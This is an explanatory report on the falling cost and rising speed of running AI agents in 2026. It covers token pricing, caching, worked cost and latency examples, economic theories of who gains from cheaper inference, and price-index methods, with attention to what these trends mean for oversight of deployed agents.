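# How cheap and fast AI inference changes who can run AI agents, and what that means for oversight

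## What it costs to run an AI agent and how fast it acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools with little human input. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that starts it and sets its task and permissions. Deployers pay for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Companies sell inference by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one.

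In late 2026, one decision by an AI agent costs about a twentieth of a cent with a small model and roughly sixty times as much with the most capable public models. "Small" here means that the model costs only cents per million tokens to serve or can run on one consumer machine. In practice, such models have up to about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The cost of completing a job also depends on how many decisions it takes and how often the agent fails.

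### The loop and the bill

A program usually called a harness sends the model a text containing the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a short passage, which may be a request to run a command or open a web page. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the whole text again. This repeats until the model's reply indicates that the task is finished, or a spending limit or a person stops it.

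The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the full record of the run. Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill therefore grows with the square of the run's length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a 10-step run reads 55,000 tokens in total, and a 100-step run reads about 5 million, roughly ninety times as many.

Providers reduce this cost with caching. They store the results of processing a text and reuse them when the same text is sent again, so a bill has three main rates: one for fresh input, a much lower one for cached input, and the highest for output. On Anthropic's *Pricing* page, cached input costs a tenth of the fresh rate for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the fresh rate,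 but a single reuse saves more than the extra charge. Caching makes long runs much cheaper, though the total amount of text the model reads still grows with the square of the run's length.

OpenAI computes the charge by multiplying the tokens in each category by their rate and adding up the results:

Cost per decision = fresh input × fresh rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate

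In September 2026, OpenAI listed its small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million fresh input tokens, $0.01 per million cached tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.1's rates that month were $10, $0.25 and $50. At those prices, a step in which an agent reads 20,000 tokens, 95% of them cached, and writes 500 costs $0.00054 with Luna and about $0.040 with Fable 5.1. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 such steps a day, which cost about $4.70 with Luna or $343 with Fable 5.1.

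Fable's cost has since dropped. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8, $0.20 and $40, so the step now costs about $0.032 and the day $275. Luna's price appears unchanged, since in November OpenAI still listed its discounted rate for slower service at the September level.

These estimates leave out the surcharge a deployer pays if the agent stores its new tokens for the next step, which would raise the cost of running Luna for a day to about $4.90. They also assume that the harness keeps the context at 20,000 tokens all day by trimming or summarising the record. Tool fees, which the estimates also leave out, can add more to the cost. Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, which is about eighteen times the price of the Luna step that requests the search. If the agent searched at every step, its deployer would pay $86 a day for searches and under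 $5 for the model.

How much the cached rate matters depends on the work. Woolf (2026) estimates in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that 90 to 100% of the input in agentic coding comes from the cache, and that cached reads make up 96 to 99% of token spending. The first estimate fits the way the agent loop works, but the second looks high for most runs. At the June 2026 rates for Claude Fable 5 ($10 fresh, $1 cached and $50 output per million tokens), a step that writes 500 tokens would have to reread about 600,000 cached tokens for cached reads to reach 96% of its cost. In Anthropic's own sample bill for a one-hour coding session, by contrast, cached reads account for less than one cent of the 43-cent total and output for 30 cents.

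### From a decision to a finished task

A cheap decision is a poor bargain if the agent seldom succeeds. The usual correction is:

Cost per completed task = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a task takes 50 of the steps above. At these prices, an attempt costs 2.7 cents with Luna and $1.59 with Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 succeeded nine times in ten, each completed task would cost an average of $1.77. Luna, the small model, would cost less per completed task if it succeeded more than about 1.5% of the time.

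The formula understates the cost of using a weak model, however. It treats attempts as independent, but a weak model will fail some tasks however often it tries. It also counts only the tokens used in a failed attempt, not any damage done. If an agent deletes the wrong files on its third attempt, the total cost is more than 2.7 cents. Finally, the formula assumes that checking results is free. A deployer's cost will be close to the formula's figure if results can be checked automatically, for example by running a program's tests, but higher if someone has to read every result. Measuring how often cheap models succeed requires benchmark trials.

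Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, reported list prices 20% lower than the previous Opus model's, while Anthropic put the saving on typical workloads at about 40%, partly because the new model needs fewer tokens to finish. By contrast, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that Haiku 5.5 splits the same long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, so a 90% price cut per token is closer to 87% per page of text.

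### How fast an agent acts

Latency is the time between a request to a model and its usable answer. For one step of an agent, with the tools included, it comes to:

Latency = waiting time + output length ÷ generation speed + tool time

Willison's tests of Haiku 5.5 provide an estimate of the middle term. At the highest effort setting, the model used 67,647 tokens to draw a pelican on a bicycle. This took 5 minutes 9 seconds, or about 219 tokens a second, and cost 3.4 cents. At that speed, the 500 tokens in the worked step take a little over two seconds. A small model can therefore easily make a decision every ten seconds, unless its tools are slow.

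The same test shows how much output length affects speed and cost. At the lowest effort setting, the drawing took 7 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent. A deployer who raises the setting can make the same model about forty times slower and more expensive on the same request. Most of the difference comes from reasoning, which is text the model generates before its answer and which providers bill as output.

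Customers can also pay more for faster service. Anthropic offers a fast mode for its larger models that generates output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra, its top model, costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Anthropic charges half price to customers who can wait for it to process their requests in bulk, but agents can make little use of this discount because each step needs the result of the previous one.

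For oversight, an agent's latency matters relative to the intervention window, the time in which an overseer can still stop the agent before its action does harm or cannot be undone. An agent that makes one decision every ten seconds makes 360 decisions between a supervisor's hourly checks.

### Three ways to run a model

Most deployers use a hosted model, which they reach over the internet on a provider's machines. They need no hardware of their own to run it and pay only for the tokens they use. The provider can see their requests and refuse them. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It also passes many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models when its safeguards flag them.

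An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The hardware can be rented by the hour, and the rent is the same whether the machine is busy or idle. The cost per decision is therefore the hourly rent divided by the number of decisions the machine makes in that hour. If a suitable machine rented for $2 an hour, or $48 a day, it would have to run about ten agents at the pace in the worked example to match Luna on cost. Rents can also rise. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported higher rental prices for GPUs, the chips that run most models.

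Instead of renting, many deployers buy tokens from a company that serves the open-weight model for them, which makes it a hosted model again. Woolf gives the April 2026 launch price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, as $0.14 for fresh input, $0.0028 for cached input and $0.28 for output. At those rates, the worked step costs $0.00033, about 40% less than with Luna.

The remaining option is to run the model on one's own computer. A $2,000 machine that lasts three years and draws 400 watts around the clock would cost $1.83 a day in hardware and $1.44 in electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $3.27 in total. That is less than Luna's $4.70, if the machine can keep up and a model small enough to fit on it can do the work. The saving is slight because hosted prices have fallen so far. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) quotes an unnamed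 industry insider who puts DeepSeek's prices close to the cost of the electricity alone. If that is right, hardly anyone can run a model at home for less. Control is the stronger reason to do so, because no provider keeps the data, refuses a request or closes the account.

### The price cuts of 2026

Chinese companies cut prices first. According to Global Times, DeepSeek cut the price of its larger V4-Pro model by 75% in late May. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 for input and $6 for output, then cut those prices by 80% five weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. On 1 September, Anthropic cut the cached rate of its Fable line by 75%. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and about an hour later OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna and the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol for at most half the price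 of their predecessors. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and matched GPT-6 Luna's rates for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reported that about 90% of requests to earlier Haiku models had stayed under that length.

At the prices in Woolf's timeline and on the companies' own lists, the worked step and the day of 8,640 steps cost:

| Model | Price in force from | One decision | One day |
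|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June 2026 | $0.0059 | $51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July 2026 | $0.0012 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | $0.00054 | $4.70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $0.054 | $467 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | $0.040 | $343 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $0.032 | $275 |

Luna's price for this step fell elevenfold in under three months, while Fable's fell by about 40% from June to November. Efficiency explains part of the drop. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that OpenAI credited better inference and caching, and Anthropic attributed the price of Opus 5.5 to the model needing less computation. Competition also explains part of the drop, but price lists don't show how much each contributed. The cause affects how long the low prices last, because a company that sells below cost to keep customers can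 raise its prices later.

Prices also go up. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracked 374 paid models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and counted 129 price cuts and 123 rises that month. Most models' prices did not change. According to EconoTimes, the average price customers paid still fell 39% from October to November. That average weights each model by its use, so it drops when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no list price changes.

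### From cheaper agents to weaker oversight

The worry about falling costs rests on three claims: that agents are getting cheaper and faster to run, that more people and organisations can therefore run them, and that monitoring and oversight become harder as a result. The 2026 price lists support the claim that costs are falling, at least for tokens, but provide much less evidence about who is buying. EconoTimes reported that paid token use grew 79% from October to November, and Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, also found use rising as prices fell. Existing customers running more agents would produce the same figures as new customers.

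Long-run price statistics show whether a given level of ability is getting cheaper, and benchmark trials show whether cheap models can finish an agent's work. To study whether more actors can then run agents, researchers use economic theory to predict who gains, experiments that put a price on misuse to estimate what an attacker can buy with a given budget, and internet scans and usage records to count who is running agents now. The most direct test of the claim about oversight is to measure how much money and time it takes to check an agent's actions. Incident reports add cases in which people failed to stop an agent in time, and legal analysis covers which controls still work when someone can run an agent without a large budget or a provider's permission.

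## Theory: who gains when running an agent gets cheaper

When running an agent gets cheaper, some people who could not afford it before now can, and those who were already paying get more for their money. Researchers call these the access effect and the performance effect. Much of the disagreement about who gains from cheap agents is about which effect is larger and how long it lasts. The theory helps identify the conditions under which more people and organisations could run agents, but it does not measure how many do.

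### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) introduced both effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, a paper on what would happen if AI systems needed less training data. They found that small firms would benefit but would not necessarily catch up with firms that own a lot of data, because the large firms' systems would improve too, and large firms often have more to gain. For example, a 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users.

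Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the argument to the computing power that goes into training. They write performance as a function of investment:

p = f(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so f(i) rises over time for every i. As a result, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A student with $5 could now train that classifier, while a company with $1,000 could train a better one.

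Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. If a useful ability appears only above some level of performance, the large investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual, by which time the large investor is well ahead again. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws to exploit or helping to design a biological weapon, to spread in the same order. Overseeing a handful of large investors would then cover the worst risks for a while, giving governments time to build defences. Large investors could help by using their stronger models for defence, though this will not work everywhere. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

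The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra investment now improves it very little and everyone else can catch up. But a system can keep getting much more useful as its test score nears the ceiling. Tucker and colleagues calculate that a system with success rate p completes p/(1 − p) tasks on average before its first error. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that average from 99 to 999. This matters a good deal for agents, which chain many decisions together. If a job takes 50 steps and any wrong step ruins it, an agent that is right on 99% of steps finishes 61% of jobs, and one that is right on 99.9% finishes 95%.

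A small lead can also matter a lot where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in securities trading or litigation, because the side that is slightly ahead may keep winning.

### From training costs to running costs

Pilz and colleagues' basic framework assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and actors can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their budgets much faster than others, and they keep some of their algorithmic advances secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that everyone benefits equally. If some innovations save more computation at large scale than at small scale, larger developers gain more from them.

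The assumption about self-trained models matters most for running costs, because hardly anyone who deploys an agent trains the model. One company spends a fortune on training, and from release day anyone with a few dollars can use the model.

This changes what determines how long followers lag behind leaders. In the training version, followers wait until training becomes cheap enough. In the running-cost version, they wait until someone releases a model with the ability, and those who can't yet afford to run it also wait for its price to fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a deployer who can afford only a hundredth of a task's current price would wait two to three years.

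The prediction that large investors will be first therefore still holds for creating dangerous abilities, but the order in which people get to use them depends heavily on the provider. A provider that hosts its model may refuse a rich customer and a poor one alike. If it publishes the parameters, it permanently gives up that control, as Pilz and colleagues note.

Running costs are also easier to divide. Someone who wants a single hard task done can buy the inference for that task alone, so the price of entry is the price of one job. Spending more then has two possible uses. If a deployer has a budget B and spends s on each task, the number of tasks is:

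n = B ÷ s

When prices fall tenfold, the deployer can attempt ten times as many tasks at the old quality, or buy more reasoning or a better model for each one. The best model on sale limits quality at any given moment, but customers can keep adding agents while capacity lasts. A company with a thousand times an individual's budget may get only slightly better answers, but it can run a thousand times as many agents. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility that, near a performance ceiling, large investors could still strengthen defence by deploying more copies of a model, or faster ones, though a well-funded attacker could do the same.

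### An illustration with assumed budgets

When the price falls, the number of new actors depends on how many had budgets just below the old price. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of actors with a budget of at least b is proportional to b^−a, a power law with exponent a. If the price falls by a factor of k, the number who can pay rises by a factor of k^a.

With an exponent of 1, one-tenth as many actors have at least ten times the budget. A 13-fold price fall, in line with measured price statistics, then multiplies the number of actors who can pay by 13. With an exponent of 0.5, budgets are spread more evenly across sizes and fewer actors have budgets just below the old price, so the same fall multiplies the number by only 3.6. The price data don't determine which exponent is right. The power law must stop holding at low prices, because the number of people with any use for an agent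 is finite.

Inference is rarely the only cost, however. Suppose that a deployer also has to spend $500 on skill, accounts and set-up, and that inference for the job starts at $1,000 and falls 13-fold twice:

| Inference | Total with set-up | Fall in the total | Growth in actors, exponent 1 | Growth in actors, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,500 | | | |
| $77 | $577 | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
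| $6 | $506 | 1.14-fold | 1.14-fold | 1.07-fold |

At an exponent of 1, the two price falls together multiply the number of actors by just under three, compared with 169 if there were no set-up cost. Even free inference would only triple the number, and after the first fall the price of inference is no longer the main barrier.

A deployer pays for set-up only once, though, and then gets the full benefit of every price cut. Someone with $10,000 has $9,500 left for inference after paying $500 for set-up, which buys 9 runs at $1,000 each, 123 at $77 and almost 1,600 at $6. Someone with $600 can afford no runs at the first price, one at the second and 16 at the third. The second price cut, from $77 to $6, therefore adds few new actors but lets deployers run about 13 times as many agents. For oversight, this means a provider would mainly have to monitor far more activity from roughly the same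 customers, rather than vet many new ones.

The $500 set-up cost may not stay fixed either. If an agent can open the accounts, install the software and explain what to do next, that cost falls and inference prices matter somewhat more again. Other costs are harder to reduce through automation. Making a pathogen takes laboratory equipment and materials, and Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling such inputs once the relevant knowledge is widely available.

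### Why the advantage of scale might shrink

The most optimistic forecast for small actors comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with a "meek" one who spends $1,000 and never raises it. Their measure is loss, which captures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They take the relationship between loss L and training computation C from published scaling laws:

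L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155

The 1.7 is a floor that more computation cannot lower. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of what remains above the floor, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

Both developers benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The rich developer also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, while the other's budget stays fixed. The rich developer's lead grows at first, then shrinks as both approach the floor, even though the difference in spending keeps growing. With these values, the paper's formula gives the largest gap a little over three years after the two budgets were last equal. Gundlach and colleagues get about ten years with an older scaling law, in which computation helps more slowly.

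They also apply the argument to someone who only runs models, on a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens. They assume the size of model this budget can run grows ninefold a year. A well-trained model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much training computation, so the user catches up much faster than the meek developer. The gap closes completely once the user can afford to run the best model.

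This calculation covers direct answers, whereas an agent may reason at length and take hundreds of steps. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the result still holds if inference substitutes for training, because extra inference then has the same diminishing returns. They are less sure that it holds for models that learn from their own output or by trial and error, since these can go beyond imitating human text. They also make an exception for contests, where an opponent can seek out the situations a weaker system handles badly. In their benchmark calculations, the large developer's advantage lasts longer when a task requires more correct steps.

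Gundlach and colleagues' data are suggestive at best. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model overall and the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed sharply. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the leading models' improvement had to slow eventually. When the researchers compared models by size instead of price, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, and they judged the data inconclusive.

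Several of the same researchers have since shown that the forecast depends on how performance is measured. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper bound, such as the share of test questions answered correctly. On a measure without a bound, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is very slow.

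They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be correct. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at an acceptable risk of failure. The first will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, because both will be right nearly every time, while the second will keep gaining from larger models. If each step fails independently with a small probability e, the longest task an agent completes half the time is about 0.69/e steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length, however low the rate already is, but takes about 90 times as much training computation under the scaling law Fogelson and colleagues use.

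The same distinction applies to misuse. Some harms require only a fixed level of ability, such as reproducing a known software vulnerability or automating a phishing campaign, and small actors should eventually reach it. Others depend on how many targets an attacker can reach or how quickly the attacker can adapt to a defender, and better-funded attackers may keep their advantage in these. Fogelson and colleagues expect the gap between small and well-funded actors to widen first, possibly for a long time, even where it eventually closes.

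### Why the best ability might stay expensive

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, gives a less hopeful forecast for small actors. It starts from a change in how AI companies were improving their models. Until about 2024 they mostly spent more on training, and users could then run the better model at a modest cost. With reasoning models, a company can also get better answers by letting the model reason for longer, which adds to the cost of each answer.

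If most further progress comes this way, Ord argues, the most capable models will be expensive to use. Raising inference a hundredfold means the same chips can serve only 1% as many copies of a model. The first systems to match people at a job could cost more than the people do. Open-weight models would matter less, because a free download doesn't help much when running the model is the main expense. Someone who stole a company's model would also have to pay to run it. Users would no longer all get the same service. Ord observes that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference.

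In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2025) kept most of this argument but now said that heavy inference would only "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open-weight models. He also made an important exception for people who want to misuse a model. They may need only a few difficult answers and can afford to spend heavily on each, so inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for them.

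The exception can be large. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, an agent step that used 100,000 times as much inference as the one costed earlier would come to about $54. A company that handles millions of requests could not afford that for each one, but an individual with one important question could. The main obstacle is that extra inference eventually stops helping. Ord notes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, though AI companies keep finding ways to delay this.

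*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) starts from the same premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about open weights. With enough inference, a smaller model can match a larger one, which narrows the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. Someone with harmful aims could then use an open-weight model instead of having to get around a hosted model's safeguards. The two positions can be reconciled, because heavy inference makes open-weight models less attractive for large volumes of work but more attractive for a few tasks that a provider would refuse. The second effect seems more important for misuse.

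Ord's forecast also depends on whether companies use the extra inference during training. They can have a model reason at length, then train a new model to reach the same answers directly. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by searching through possible moves, training its network to predict the results of the search, and repeating the process many times. Eventually the network played at about the level of a human professional without any search. If language models can improve in this way, users could get, for the price of a short answer, abilities that once took heavy inference, and the access effect would return. In his October 2025 report, Ord thought this plausible but noted that no AI company had yet visibly succeeded with it.

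Even without such a breakthrough, the expense may not last. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, responds to Ord's later argument that training by trial and error helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast and that the data behind Ord's estimates are thin. Ord could accept the first point and still be right about the frontier, because each ability may start out expensive and become cheap while the best ability available at any moment stays expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks the same question about the hourly cost of agents, which benchmark trials can help answer.

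### Why richer actors might stay ahead with cheap agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) argues that large differences in power could remain even if everyone could afford a good agent, because availability (whether someone can use an agent at all) is only one of three things that matter. The others are quality (how capable, fast and reliable the agent is, and which tools it can use) and quantity (how many agents someone can run).

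Falling inference prices affect these unevenly. They help with availability, but Sharp and colleagues point out that a working agent requires software and know-how as well as access to a model. They expect natural-language interfaces to make technical skill less important over time. Cheap inference helps less with tool use. If a bank or software company decides which agents may connect to its systems, a lower token price does not give an agent access.

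Price gaps between models can also widen while every price falls. In June 2026, the same agent step cost about nine times as much with Claude Fable as with Luna, and by November about 60 times as much. This fits the warning in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices, that cheap models could reach everyone while only the wealthiest could afford the most powerful ones. But a price ratio doesn't measure how much better the expensive model is, and users gain very little by paying more if the cheap one is good enough for the job.

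Money can also buy speed. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which users bid for faster service when demand exceeds capacity, and software adjusts the bids to fit each user's budget. In its experiments, the auction increased the total benefit to users and kept the latency advantages of a leading serving system. It would also let users with more money move ahead in the queue. Being first can decide a trade, or whether an attacker exploits a software flaw before the software's owner fixes it.

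The most distinctive part of the argument is about how many agents someone can run. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce rather than owning a better tool. A well-funded campaign could flood a public consultation with submissions, and a firm could have its agents negotiate with thousands of customers at once. But the benefit rarely grows in proportion to the number of agents. In the research that Sharp and colleagues review, similar agents tend to duplicate one another's work, so returns can diminish sharply, while teams of varied agents do better. Several weaker agents can sometimes beat a single stronger one, which would help people who cannot afford the best model.

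Sharp and colleagues do not predict that inequality must grow. Cheap agents could help a small company do work that once required a large staff, or help consumers compare prices and contest bad terms. The outcome depends partly on whether people are competing. Someone whose agent fills in a benefits form correctly loses nothing if a richer person has a better agent, but when two agents bargain over the same contract, the difference between them may decide the result.

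### Observations that would separate the predictions

The forecasts are partly about different things, so a single benchmark cannot show which is right. The most useful test would fix the amount spent on each task, say at $1, and track how far the results fall behind the best results at any price. *Meek Models* implies that the gap on a fixed set of tasks should eventually close, while Ord's view of inference at deployment implies that it should persist on the hardest tasks, because the best results will keep requiring more spending. Researchers would need to report both an agent's success rate and the longest task it can finish, because Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap can disappear on one measure and grow on the other.

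Existing data support each side in different subjects. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, even as any fixed level of performance became cheaper. When they capped the cost, progress levelled off on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, roughly as Ord's argument would predict. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, scores rose at a similar rate whatever the budget, and a model that cost $0.10 to run was only about three months behind one that cost $1. Scores also rose at a similar rate across budgets on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs and the closest of the three to an agent's work, but the sample contained only 19 models. All the data end in November 2025, before the price cuts of 2026.

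Testing the theory in *Agentic Inequality* requires having agents compete against one another as well as benchmarking them. Sharp and colleagues propose measuring the performance gap between free and premium agents, how agents of different ability fare in controlled strategic contests, and how agent use varies with income and location. Researchers could also give both sides of a contest the same model and vary only the number of agents. If the side with more agents keeps winning, equal access to good models will not produce equal power, however cheap those models become.

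None of these tests would show whether price keeps new actors out. To find out, researchers would have to follow first-time deployers before and after a price cut and record how much each spends. If the price of inference is the barrier, each large cut should bring in many new deployers with small budgets. If skill and set-up are the barrier, most of the growth should come from existing deployers running more agents.

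## Price statistics: how fast a given level of ability gets cheaper

Estimates of how fast AI inference gets cheaper vary widely, with one at 7% a year and another at 92%, a 13-fold drop. The researchers used largely the same kinds of public price lists and benchmark scores. Their estimates differ because some tracked the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, some tracked the prices of individual models, and some adjusted for the measured ability of every model on sale. A deployer who can afford a hundredth of a task's current price would have to wait less than two years if prices fell 92% a year, but more than sixty if they fell 7%.

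These statistics test the claim that agents are getting cheaper to run. They don't include the number of buyers, so they can't show whether lower prices lead anyone new to run agents.

### One market, three answers

Suppose a market has two models in January and four in December. The prices of the original two don't change, and all four use the same number of tokens for a given task.

| Model | On sale | Ability score | Price per task |
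|---|---|---|---|
| A | January and December | 50 | $1 |
| B | January and December | 70 | $10 |
| C | December only | 70 | $1 |
| D | December only | 90 | $10 |

A matched-model index tracks each model's price over time. Models A and B cost the same in December as in January, and C and D have no January price to compare with, so the index shows no change.

The threshold method tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. A score of 70 cost $10 in January and $1 in December, a tenfold fall. A score of 50 cost $1 in both months, so the measured fall depends on which score the researcher picks.

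A hedonic index compares prices at constant quality across everything on sale. Economists build one by fitting a regression such as:

log p = α + βθ + δ_t

Here p is a model's price, θ is its ability, α is a constant, and β measures how steeply price rises with ability. The month effect δ_t is the part of the price level in month t that ability does not explain, and the index tracks changes in it. In the line fitted to the example's six prices, price doubles with every ten points of ability. The geometric mean price is $3.16 in both months, but average ability rises from 60 to 70. Buyers get ten more points for the same money, so the price of a given ability has halved.

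All the improvement in this market comes from new models, and a matched-model index omits that improvement by design. Zhu (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence* that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index, with no hedonic adjustment.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

In March 2025, Epoch AI applied the threshold method to prices per token. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, at a price of $37.50 per million tokens. This was a low bar, since guessing scores about 25%. Over the next fourteen months, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Google each released a cheaper model that did at least as well, and by May 2024 the price was $0.13. It had barely changed by December 2024, when the cheapest option was Microsoft's Phi 4 at $0.12, although Phi 4 scored 53%. The trend line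 through these prices falls 40-fold a year. Other scores gave rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest drops were also the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

Models use different numbers of tokens to answer the same question, so Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cheapest way to reach a score could involve a different model, a different reasoning setting or a shorter answer. The cost of a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

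Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. A reasoning model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of $0.30 a question. A little under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004. This 725-fold drop is about 80-fold a year, well above the average rate. At Luna's price after OpenAI's July cut, $0.0004 buys only about 300 tokens of output, so the model must have answered with very little written reasoning. An index of token prices would not capture any saving from shorter answers.

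Price falls this steep are typical just after a model first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price initially falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but that two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then erode. The rate also varies by subject, with costs falling 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

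*The Price of Progress* also used the threshold approach to reach its estimate that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues counted the tokens each model used and compared only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so they leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The central estimate is 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, it is 4.7-fold, but this is based on 13 price observations and the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, where a value below 1 means that costs rose. The evidence for rapid price falls is therefore much better for exam questions than for tasks that resemble an agent's work.

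Gundlach and colleagues also split GPQA Diamond scores into bands. The cost of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of one in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The invented market has the same pattern, with a steep fall at 70 points and none at 50. Costs may fall more slowly for easy jobs because they are already so cheap that there is little left to cut.

### Prices across the whole market

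Companies seldom change a model's price once it is on sale. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked model versions sold on the OpenRouter marketplace from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of weekly observations. Their matched-model index falls 14% a year when all versions are weighted equally. It rises about 11% a year when versions are weighted by use, because the developers of two popular ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their promotional launch prices once customers had adopted them. Zhu, whose main results cover January 2025 to July 2026, finds a matched-model fall of 7% a year.

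Both papers find that prices fall much faster when the comparison holds ability constant. Zhang and colleagues' hedonic index falls 71% a year, and Zhu's falls about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to an ability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. The average list price of models on sale rose 7% a year, so the whole decline came from newer models offering more ability at similar prices.

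That decline came in a few jumps. February and September 2025 account for half of it, and Zhu attributes 43% of the September drop to one cheap model, GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The data end just as OpenAI and Anthropic began the price cuts of late 2026, so they cannot show how long the pause lasted.

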